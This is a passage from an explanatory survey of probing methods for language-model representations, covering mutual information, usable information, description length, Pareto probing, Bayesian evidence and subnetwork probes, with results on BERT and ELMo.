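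In practice, researchers estimate the gain by training one probe on R and another on c(R), then subtracting the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. The error in this estimate is the difference between the two probes' KL divergences, so the estimated gain can be too high, too low, or even negative.

### Results in eleven languages

The experiment used a multilingual version of BERT and treebanks in eleven languages, whose training sets ranged from about 3,000 words (Marathi) to 1.2 million (Czech). The main control was fastText, a set of context-free word vectors trained separately for each language. For every estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

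They used two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of a word and its parent and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. The table shows the bits of uncertainty left by each probe and BERT's gain over fastText as a percentage of the labels' entropy.

| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency label: BERT | fastText | Gain |
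|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 4.1% |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 12.2% |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −2.0% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.8% | 0.77 | 1.13 | 8.6% |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 4.4% | 1.39 | 1.65 | 6.5% |
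| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5% | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1% | 1.09 | 1.31 | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 0.63 | 0.93 | 8.0% |

BERT beat the word-type baseline on part-of-speech tagging in only five of the eleven languages. It beat the baseline on dependency labeling in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that a word's part of speech is not very ambiguous, which makes tagging a poor test of what a model represents about context.

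The 12% looks small because it is a share of all the uncertainty about the label, most of which the word alone removes. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained after using the word alone.

Negative gains are impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the ones they observed to finite training data, which left the BERT probe further from the true probabilities than the fastText probe. Another factor may be that one BERT model covered all eleven languages, while each language had its own fastText vectors.

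A second control, one-hot vectors that only identify the word, shows how large such errors can be. In theory they contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText vectors do, since anyone with the word can look up its fastText vector. Yet in Turkish the one-hot probe left 0.88 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, while the fastText probe left 0.23. That 0.65-bit gap is entirely estimation error, and it is five times the gap between fastText and BERT. With errors this large, the estimates mostly reflect how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector. Pimentel and colleagues reached much the same conclusion and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" properly, though they didn't attempt it themselves.

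### Is the dichotomy false after all?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang. They rearranged the equation for cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

Because the entropy of the tags is fixed, a probe's cross-entropy can be low either because the representation contains a lot of information about the tags or because the KL divergence is small. Zhu and Rudzicz equate a small KL divergence with the probe having learned the task. Hewitt and Liang described the same two explanations.

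For a single representation, this argument doesn't refute Pimentel and colleagues. The KL divergence can't fall below zero, so a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits out of 3.0 still guarantees at least 2.7 bits of information, however well the probe learned. The argument is stronger when researchers compare representations. If probes on two models reach 0.3 and 0.6 bits, the difference could come from the information in the representations or from how well the probes learned. If both models keep their inputs distinct, they contain the same information, so the whole difference must come from how well the probes learned. Together, the two papers imply that comparing models by probing measures only how easily a probe can learn the task from each model.

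Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If researchers compute selectivity from cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both methods estimate the mutual information with an error of the same form, which is the KL divergence on the real task minus the KL divergence on the control, plus a constant. Either method works well when the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well.

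The derivation assumes the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design they aren't, because the word type determines the label and the representation reveals the word type. The conclusion can still hold, but for a different reason, which is that the relevant term is constant if the representation always identifies the word.

Their experiment supports the equivalence less than they claimed. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations were weak: 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because it is on par with the correlation between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are also weak (0.06 to 0.18). The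 two criteria could easily lead a researcher to choose different probes.

### Usable information

The ideal reader in the definition of mutual information has unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with one who can use only a chosen set of prediction functions, V. V might contain all linear classifiers, or all MLPs of a certain size. The V-entropy H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in V can achieve, and H_V(T) is the lowest achievable without the representation. Their difference is the usable information, or V-information:

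I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text because unlimited computation could break the code. For a reader with ordinary abilities, it contains almost no usable information, so decrypting it creates usable information. BERT could do something similar to a sentence. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information easier to use rather than creating new information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information if it stores the property in a highly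 non-linear form.

This small change to the definition restores the case for simple probes. A linear probe is a poor instrument for measuring total mutual information, but it is the right one for measuring the information usable by a linear reader. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved limits on the estimation error that depend on the number of samples and the complexity of V, whereas mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors.

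### Conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang took up this idea in their reply, *Conditional probing* (2021), written with Ethayarajh and another co-author. They noted that a system assigning every sentence an arbitrary serial number would match BERT in mutual information. They concluded that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing", whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing itself was in doubt.

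They also changed how researchers subtract a baseline. The usual method trains one probe on the representation and another on a baseline B, such as the context-free word vector, and compares their scores. A representation that marked only whether a word departs from its usual tag would flag "running" in "the running of the office", but it would not identify the word. By itself it would predict tags badly and score below the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

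Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes. One receives B joined to the representation, the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros, and the difference in their scores estimates I_V(R → T | B), the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. With mutual information, subtracting the baseline's information and conditioning on the baseline give the same gain whenever the baseline is a function of the representation. The two can differ when V is limited, since a representation may contain the word's identity in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

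Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test whether ELMo's first layer does better than its second on parts of speech only because it makes words easier to identify, a question Hewitt and Liang had left open. With linear probes and the usual subtraction, layer 1 added 0.20 bits beyond the word vectors and layer 2 added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Ease of identifying words explained about half of layer 1's lead on these coarse tags, and more on a finer set of tags, but layer 1 stayed slightly ahead.

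In RoBERTa, the usual method suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors fades, while the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

### Limiting the data instead of the probe

Usable information assumes that the reader finds the best function in V, as if labelled data were unlimited. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) treats the data as limited. It defines ease of extraction by how much a learner has been able to find out about the task, whereas earlier proposals used the probe's size or the description length of its labels.

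Their Bayesian mutual information describes a learner who starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a labelled dataset d:

I(R → T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d).

Both terms are cross-entropies, which measure how well the learner's current beliefs predict real tags, first without the representation and then with it. Their difference is zero before the learner sees any data, provided that the learner starts with no beliefs about how representations relate to tags. With unlimited data, the difference approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's set of possible beliefs includes the truth, and usable information if it doesn't. In between, it can be negative, because a learner with few examples may draw false conclusions from the representation.

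Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this quantity for 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. Random word vectors had much lower values than fastText at first, but the gap slowly closed as the data grew, which fits the theory that both contain the same information. In English, probes extracted information fastest from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. On dependency labels, BERT-like representations had negative values when data were very scarce, while fastText stayed positive. Long vectors make it easy for a probe to overfit a few examples.

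Exact Bayesian updating isn't feasible for an MLP, so Pimentel and Cotterell approximated it by training ordinary probes with a penalty on large weights. Their measurements are in effect learning curves, similar to those Zhang and Bowman produced by training probes on different amounts of data. The framework also explains what the curves measure and what value they approach as the data grows.

### A probe shaped like part of the model

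Usable information depends on V, and the theory gives no rule for choosing V. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately left the choice open, treating V as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property. The same problem has since appeared in another method, causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network maps to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They saw no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity once the usual restriction to linear maps is lifted.

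*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposed that V should contain exactly the functions that a given component of the model can compute, so the probe should have the same architecture as that component. For the last layer, this means a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio had argued, but the principle gives no special reason to use one elsewhere.

They modeled their syntax probe on the attention head, the only component that has access to several words at once. This attentional probe has the same structure as a real head but learns its own weights from annotated sentences. It treats the attention between two words as the strength of a possible grammatical link. The probability of a whole dependency tree is the product of its link strengths, divided by the sum of these products for all possible trees.

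They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. They used this total for every model because the data-processing argument implies that it doesn't vary between models. The probe extracted 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, each at its best layer. It could not extract most of the information from an untrained BERT. So this definition, unlike mutual information, distinguishes trained models from untrained ones.

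A head with this architecture *could* therefore use most of a sentence's syntax. Pimentel and colleagues also fed the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, without any training, and found that no head's weights closely resembled a syntax tree. Different heads might each track a few relations, but the probe can't show whether they do. The 28.0 bits are an upper limit on what a head extracts, and Pimentel and colleagues did not determine how far below it the real heads fall.

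## The case for charging the probe for its complexity

Hewitt and Liang limited the probe's complexity before using it, while Pimentel and colleagues advised researchers to allow larger probes. A middle position accepts probes of any size but counts their complexity as part of the result. Under this approach, a probe that tags words well with a few simple rules is better evidence about the representation than one that needs a million finely adjusted weights to reach the same accuracy.

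In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both accuracy and complexity in bits. Their score, description length, is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. In a blog post about the method, Voita (2020) objects to tuning probes on control tasks, because a researcher who adjusts a probe until it does badly on one set of random labels can't know whether it is still reasonable for other tasks.

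### The sender and the receiver

Alice and Bob both have the representations of n words. Alice also has the correct tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With K possible tags and no other knowledge, she uses the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per tag.

Now suppose they also share a trained probe. Both can run it on the representations, so both know what probability it gives to each tag. Alice can use short codewords for probable tags and long ones for improbable tags. A tag with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the whole message costs

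−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the representation of word i and yᵢ is its tag. This is the probe's cross-entropy, added up over the words instead of averaged.

The catch is that Bob doesn't have the probe, because training it requires the tags. Alice has to convey it to him somehow, and Voita and Titov use two ways of counting what that costs. (Nobody builds the transmission system. Researchers only calculate how long the messages would be.)

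### Sending the weights: the variational code

Alice could write out every weight of the probe to a fixed number of digits and then send the tags. This wastes bits, since many weights hardly affect the predictions and don't need to be precise.

In the variational code, Alice and Bob first agree on a *prior* α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the rest. The description length is

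L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ),

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the cost of the tags. The KL divergence is the cost of the weights, and it is zero for any weight whose distribution is still the prior. Training minimises the sum, so it makes a weight precise only if the precision saves more bits on the tags than it costs. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole hidden units, which means that training also prunes the probe.

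### Learning from earlier labels: the online code

With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training algorithm and the random seed. Alice sends a first block of tags with the uniform code. Both of them train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total is

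L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p_θⱼ(block j+1 | its representations),

where θⱼ are the weights after training on the first tⱼ labels and j runs from 1 to S−1.

Sending 1,000 labels in four classes takes 2,000 bits under the uniform code. The table gives made-up code lengths for sending them in three blocks, once with real labels and once with a random labelling.

| Block | Labels | Real: bits per label | Real: total | Random: bits per label | Random: total |
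|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.8 | 240 | 1.9 | 570 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.3 | 180 | 1.5 | 900 |
| All | 1,000 | | 620 | | 1,670 |

A probe trained on 100 real labels predicts the next 300 fairly well, while one trained on 100 random labels has learned almost nothing that applies to the next block. Even if both probes eventually reached the same accuracy, the random labels would have taken more bits to send by then.

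The online code has no separate term for the probe, but one can calculate the probe's contribution afterwards. If the code takes 620 bits, and a probe trained on all 1,000 real labels could encode them in 250, the other 370 bits are the extra length from having to learn the probe along the way. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that this length depends on the learning algorithm, with no explicit penalty on the size of the model. That suits neural networks, because the number of weights is a poor guide to their complexity.

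Zhang and Bowman varied the amount of training data, and Hewitt and Liang varied the size of the probe. Voita and Titov regard both methods as indirect ways of measuring what the online and variational codes measure directly. Mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, but two representations with the same mutual information can have very different description lengths if one needs a more complicated probe.

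### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data and default probe, an MLP with two hidden layers and low selectivity. The table shows accuracy in per cent and code length in kilobits, first for the real tags and then for the control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control | Variational code: real / control | Online code: real / control |
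|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the two accuracies look fairly close, but encoding the control labels takes more than five times as many bits. The uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits, so the probe compresses the real tags about 60-fold and the random ones 11-fold. The control task also leaves a larger probe after pruning. Each hidden layer started with 1,000 units, and training left 55 and 35 for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

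Layer 0 is a harder test, because accuracy there is higher on the random labels. Its vectors are context-free, so they can't distinguish the noun "running" from the verb, which matters for the real tags but not for the control task. The code for the control task is still longer than the code for the real tags. Voita and Titov call it twice as long, though their figures give a ratio of 1.6 or 1.7.

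They then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, though the size of the gap depended on the probe. The variational code for the real tags stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits. The control codes varied much more. At layer 1, the online code for the control task ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and it was longest for the smallest probes, which presumably had trouble memorising so many arbitrary labels.

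Description length can also separate layers that have nearly the same accuracy. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the code was clearly shorter for layer 1 every time. Layer 1's code may be shorter partly because words are easier to identify there, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, since the code for the control task is also shorter at that layer (470 kilobits against 612).

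*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses the online code and control tasks together on a time-series model. By its standard, a selective probe should compress the control labels no better than the uniform code does. The ELMo probes would fail this standard badly, because a control task built on word types is compressible by design.

### Trained and untrained networks

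For their second baseline, Voita and Titov randomised everything above ELMo's word vectors, as Tenney and colleagues had. They used seven edge-probing tasks. These are the variational codes, in kilobits, for five of them:

| Task | Word vectors only | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Constituents | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Named entities | 40 | 34 | 27 |
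| Semantic roles | 411 | 306 | 228 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

The trained network has the shortest code on every task in the table, but the untrained one does surprisingly well on parts of speech. Adding context there saves 210 kilobits with the untrained network, about three quarters of the 274 saved with the trained one. Voita and Titov conclude that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context. This is true of their compression ratios with the online code, but not of these figures for parts of speech.

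The two codes usually agree. The one exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code is slightly shorter for the untrained network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8), but the online code is much shorter for the trained network (55 against 65). A small difference in description length therefore deserves some caution, at least until both codes show it.

### The answer depends on how much data there is

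Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, pointed out that description length depends on the dataset used to measure it. The online code adds up a probe's losses from the first label to the last, so a representation that helps early on can have a shorter description length than another on a small dataset but a longer one on a large dataset.

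They showed this on the same part-of-speech task. With 461 labelled examples, ELMo's layer 0, which consists of context-free vectors, had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. A researcher with only the small dataset would have concluded that layer 0 was the best layer for identifying parts of speech.

Whitney and colleagues proposed that researchers decide in advance how good a probe has to be. If ε is the highest acceptable loss and L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, the *surplus description length* is

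Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε).

Once the loss stays below ε, further data adds nothing to the sum. With ε set at 0.1, layer 1 reached this target with about 238,000 examples, layer 2 needed the whole dataset, and layer 0 never reached it. With 461 examples, no layer reached it, so the method gave only lower bounds and no ranking. The result still depends on the probe and its training algorithm, and now also on ε, but the researcher must at least state ε.

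### Pareto probing

Description length combines accuracy and complexity in a single number, whereas Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure them separately in *Pareto Probing*. They train many probes on one representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If three probes have complexities of 10, 40 and 60 and accuracies of 90%, 92% and 91%, the third is not Pareto optimal, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The other two lie on the *Pareto frontier*, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

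Representations can be compared by a single number, the *Pareto hypervolume*, which with two criteria is the area under the frontier. Computing it requires an upper limit on complexity, because otherwise the area could be infinite. Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting the frontiers as well, since two frontiers with the same area can have different shapes.

They measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, they used two properties of the weight matrix:

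- The *rank* is the number of independent directions in the representation that the probe can use. Hewitt and Liang had limited it to ten in their tuned linear probe.
- The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in each direction. Adding a multiple of this norm to the training loss pushes the probe towards fewer and weaker directions.

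For MLPs, they measured memorisation by shuffling the labels among all the tokens, retraining the same kind of probe, and recording its accuracy on the shuffled training data. Two tokens of "running" can then have different labels, unlike in a control task, so accuracy on new sentences would be uninformative.

### What wins when only simplicity counts

Pimentel and colleagues tested part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. When they allowed only linear probes with a very small nuclear norm, a one-hot encoding of the word was the best representation in every language, ahead of BERT. They call it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot vectors contain more linguistic structure than BERT, and they take the result as proof that simplicity can't be the only goal.

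Their explanation is that word identity is the most useful single clue in these tasks, and a very simple probe can't use much more than that. A one-hot vector encodes only word identity, whereas BERT's representations mix it with other information.

The set-up may also have raised the one-hot word vectors' score. The researchers trained these vectors together with the probe and kept all other vectors fixed, but the nuclear norm measured only the probe's matrix, so it could have left out some of the learning. Fixed random vectors identify words equally well, yet their hypervolume for English parts of speech was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the one-hot vectors. With complexity measured by memorisation, both scored 0.70.

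Allowing more complex probes didn't always put BERT ahead of simpler representations. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at least one of fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm.

### Easy tasks hide the difference

Pimentel and colleagues attribute much of this to the tasks. Giving each word its most frequent label in the training data scores 86% on English parts of speech and 68% on dependency labels, so a representation of context can improve the results only to a limited extent. They call such tasks "toyish" and propose full dependency parsing instead.

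In dependency labelling the probe receives each word's parent, but in parsing it has to find the parent among all the words in the sentence. The probe was a simplified version of a standard parser. It transformed each word's representation in two ways, once as a possible parent and once as a dependent, and scored every pair. The researchers removed the parser's LSTM, so any information about context had to come from the representations. The table gives hypervolumes for English, with complexity measured by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

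| Representation | Part of speech | Dependency labels | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One-hot | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Random vectors | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

BERT's lead over fastText grew from 0.04 on parts of speech to 0.17 on parsing. BERT also led clearly on parsing in Basque (0.45 against 0.35) and Finnish (0.51 against 0.38). Its lead was small in Turkish, and fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 against 0.25). The Marathi treebank is tiny, so a probe has few sentences from which to learn a task as hard as parsing.

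These results depend on what "complexity" means. Memorising shuffled labels tests what a whole family of probes could learn, while the variational code measures the complexity of the particular probe that training produced. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units might be able to memorise almost anything and still learn a simple rule. Pimentel and colleagues say that how to measure complexity is a very open problem, and they ask researchers to specify which kind they mean.

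### Who chooses the prior?

Pimentel and colleagues also object to description length itself. The number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on the prior, and a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. In an extreme case, suppose Alice and Bob agree on a prior that puts half its probability on the weights of one excellent tagger. Sending that tagger then takes one bit, so a probe that contains all the knowledge counts as simple. The online code has no explicit prior, but the choice of architecture and training algorithm has a similar effect, because it determines which patterns a probe learns from few examples.

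Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, responded by letting the data choose the prior. They score a representation together with a probe specification P, which consists of an architecture and a prior over its weights. The score is the Bayesian model *evidence*, the probability that this combination gives to the correct labels before any training:

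p(y | r, P) = ∫ p(y | r, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

The integral averages over all the weights θ that the prior allows. If a probe is too simple, it gives the correct labels a low probability whatever its weights. An overly flexible probe could produce almost any labelling, so it spreads its probability over all of them, leaving little for the correct one. The evidence is highest for the simplest probe that explains the labels well enough.

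The evidence is also closely related to description length, since its negative logarithm is a code length and the variational code is an upper bound on that length. But Immer and colleagues use it differently. They search for the specification with the highest evidence for each representation, then compare the representations by those highest values. The candidates were linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers, with varying weight decay, which corresponds to a tighter or looser prior.

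This makes the prior harder to manipulate, since nobody picks it by hand. But the researcher still chooses the candidate specifications, and an unsuitable set could bias the comparison toward one representation.

Immer and colleagues tested probes on 28 tasks. On word-level tasks and dependency labelling, which covered six languages, the best probe for representations other than random vectors was usually an MLP. They take this as evidence against choosing linear probes for their simplicity alone. Linear probes could also be too complex. On German parts of speech, a linear probe on BERT overfitted unless weight decay was strong enough, and for English the best linear probes had many weights pushed to practically zero.

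FastText beat BERT on tense, and on every word-level task in Turkish. Turkish builds words from long strings of suffixes, and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words, which probably explains the Turkish result. BERT was better on dependency labels in all six languages.

Immer and colleagues found that random representations never beat pretrained ones, and they present this as a solution to the puzzle that Zhang and Bowman had raised. But one of their random baselines gave every token a new random vector, which contains no information, and the other gave each word type its own random vector. The experiment left out untrained networks, the baseline that had produced the puzzle.

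The integral is also too hard to compute exactly for a neural network. Immer and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which finds one good set of weights and assumes that the probability falls off around it in a bell shape. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) warns that this approximation heavily penalises models with many parameters, even when they are simple in practice. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the approximation is sensitive to the width of the prior and considers only one optimum when a network may have many, but still judges it a reasonable way to select models. Considering only one optimum isn't a problem for linear probes, which have no separate optima, but it can be for the MLPs that won most of the word-level comparisons.

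## The case for using the model itself as the probe: subnetworks and trained prompts

Restricting a probe, enlarging it or penalizing its complexity still leaves a separate classifier on top of the language model, and that classifier can learn the task itself. Some researchers have tried to remove the classifier by using the model as its own probe. They either switch off parts of the model until the rest performs the linguistic task, or keep the model whole and train a prompt that makes it output the answer to the probing question as its next token.

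### Finding a tagger by deleting weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed a "subtractive" probe. It sets some of BERT's pretrained weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, without adding new ones. A neuron that computes 2a + 3b − 4c can be changed to compute 2a + 3b, but not 5a + 3b. If BERT can parse sentences after some of its weights are removed, the weights that do the parsing were presumably there already.

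The choice of which weights to keep is called a mask, and it amounts to a long row of on/off switches. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, works by small adjustments, so it can't flip a switch. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced each switch with a noisy dial, a technique from earlier work on shrinking networks. For weight i, training adjusts a number θᵢ, and the dial's setting Zᵢ at each training step is

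Sᵢ = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θᵢ)/β)

Zᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2 Sᵢ − 0.1)).

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply Sᵢ changes between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the weight by Zᵢ. Zᵢ is exactly 0 when Sᵢ is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when Sᵢ is above about 0.92, so a weight can be removed entirely or kept unchanged. A higher θᵢ makes the weight more likely to be kept.

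Training minimises the errors on the linguistic task plus a sparsity penalty, λR, where R is the average probability that a dial is not at zero. A weight is kept only if it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it constant (at 1 in the main experiments). They also used one dial for all of a neuron's weights in a matrix, so there were far fewer dials to train than with one per weight.

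The method still adds a small trained classification head on top of BERT, because BERT has no output for labels such as parts of speech. Cao and colleagues trained this head together with the mask. For part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, the head is a linear probe. For dependency parsing, it is a larger component, taken from a standard parser, that scores pairs of words as parent and dependent.

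### Results on pretrained and reset BERT

Cao and colleagues compared the subnetwork probe with an MLP probe, which inserts a hidden layer of about 1.2 million weights between BERT's output and the same kind of head. They ran both probes on pretrained BERT, on a BERT that kept its word vectors but had everything above them reset, and on a fully reset BERT. For reference, they also fine-tuned each network, training all its weights on the task.

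The tagging scores are accuracies. For parsing, the score is the percentage of words that receive both the right parent and the right grammatical relation. For named entities, it is F1.

| Task | State of BERT | Subnetwork probe | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Reset above word vectors | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Fully reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
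| Dependency parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Reset above word vectors | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Fully reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entities | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Reset above word vectors | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Fully reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On the pretrained model, the subnetwork probe scores higher than the MLP probe in every comparison, by ten points on parsing. The results on the reset models are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. For named entities, the subnetwork probe scores 22 points lower than the MLP on the fully reset model, as intended. For parsing, the difference on that model is three points, and the two probes tie when the reset model keeps BERT's word vectors.

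Part-of-speech tagging is an exception, because both reset models score slightly higher under the subnetwork probe than under the MLP, by 1.0 and 2.4 points. On this task, the subnetwork probe therefore learned at least as much by itself as the MLP did. Raising the sparsity penalty λ to 25 removes the exception. The subnetwork probe then scores 0.4 points above the MLP on pretrained BERT and 0.3 and 0.5 points below it on the reset models, differences too small to favour either method. The same penalty also cuts the subnetwork probe's named-entity score on pretrained BERT from 88 to 72.

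The ten-point lead on parsing should also be interpreted carefully, because the MLP has access only to BERT's final output, whereas the mask reaches into every layer. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and count the use of the entire model as one source of their probe's strength, but it also changes what the accuracy measures. An ordinary probe tests the representations that BERT computes when it processes text normally, while a subnetwork probe tests those it would compute with some of its weights missing, which might never occur in normal use. A high score is therefore evidence about what BERT's weights can compute, and only indirectly about what its representations contain.

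### What 72 bits can buy

Cao and colleagues also compared the probes at different levels of complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to send a probe's parameters. Each entry in a mask takes one bit because it is either on or off. For the MLP, they plotted a range from 1 to 32 bits per weight, since the number of bits a real number needs depends on its precision.

At the coarsest setting, one mask bit controls an entire weight matrix. BERT has six of these matrices in each of its 12 layers, so the whole mask takes 72 bits. Cao and colleagues found that this was enough for high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, whereas the MLP's accuracy had already dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the MLP at every level of complexity, even when each MLP weight was counted as only one bit.

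The striking figure of 72 bits leaves out the classification head. For tagging, the head has 768 trained weights per tag, and the parser's head has many more. Both probes use a head, so leaving it out doesn't directly favour either, but the 72 bits aren't enough to tag a sentence without the head.

The MLP's curve is also a problem because Cao and colleagues simplified the MLP by passing everything through fewer intermediate numbers, down to a single one. A very narrow MLP discards information that the head could have used without it. The natural choice for the simplest probe is the head alone on unpruned BERT, which has zero bits of complexity by this count because a mask that keeps everything doesn't need to be encoded. The published comparison omits this probe, so we can't tell from the 72-bit result how much the choice of matrices contributed.

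### A mask can learn too

Cao and colleagues themselves cite evidence that training a mask can teach a network a new task, even though the mask only removes weights. Mallya and colleagues had adapted an image network trained on one dataset to new tasks by learning a mask over its weights, and other researchers had used masks on language models instead of fine-tuning. Training a mask involves thousands of choices about which weights to keep, each guided by labelled examples, and accuracy on the task depends on all of them.

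The issue matters in Kumon and Yanaka's *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). They trained a small transformer from scratch on sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". They then tested it on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). The model had to translate each sentence into Japanese or convert it into a logical form.

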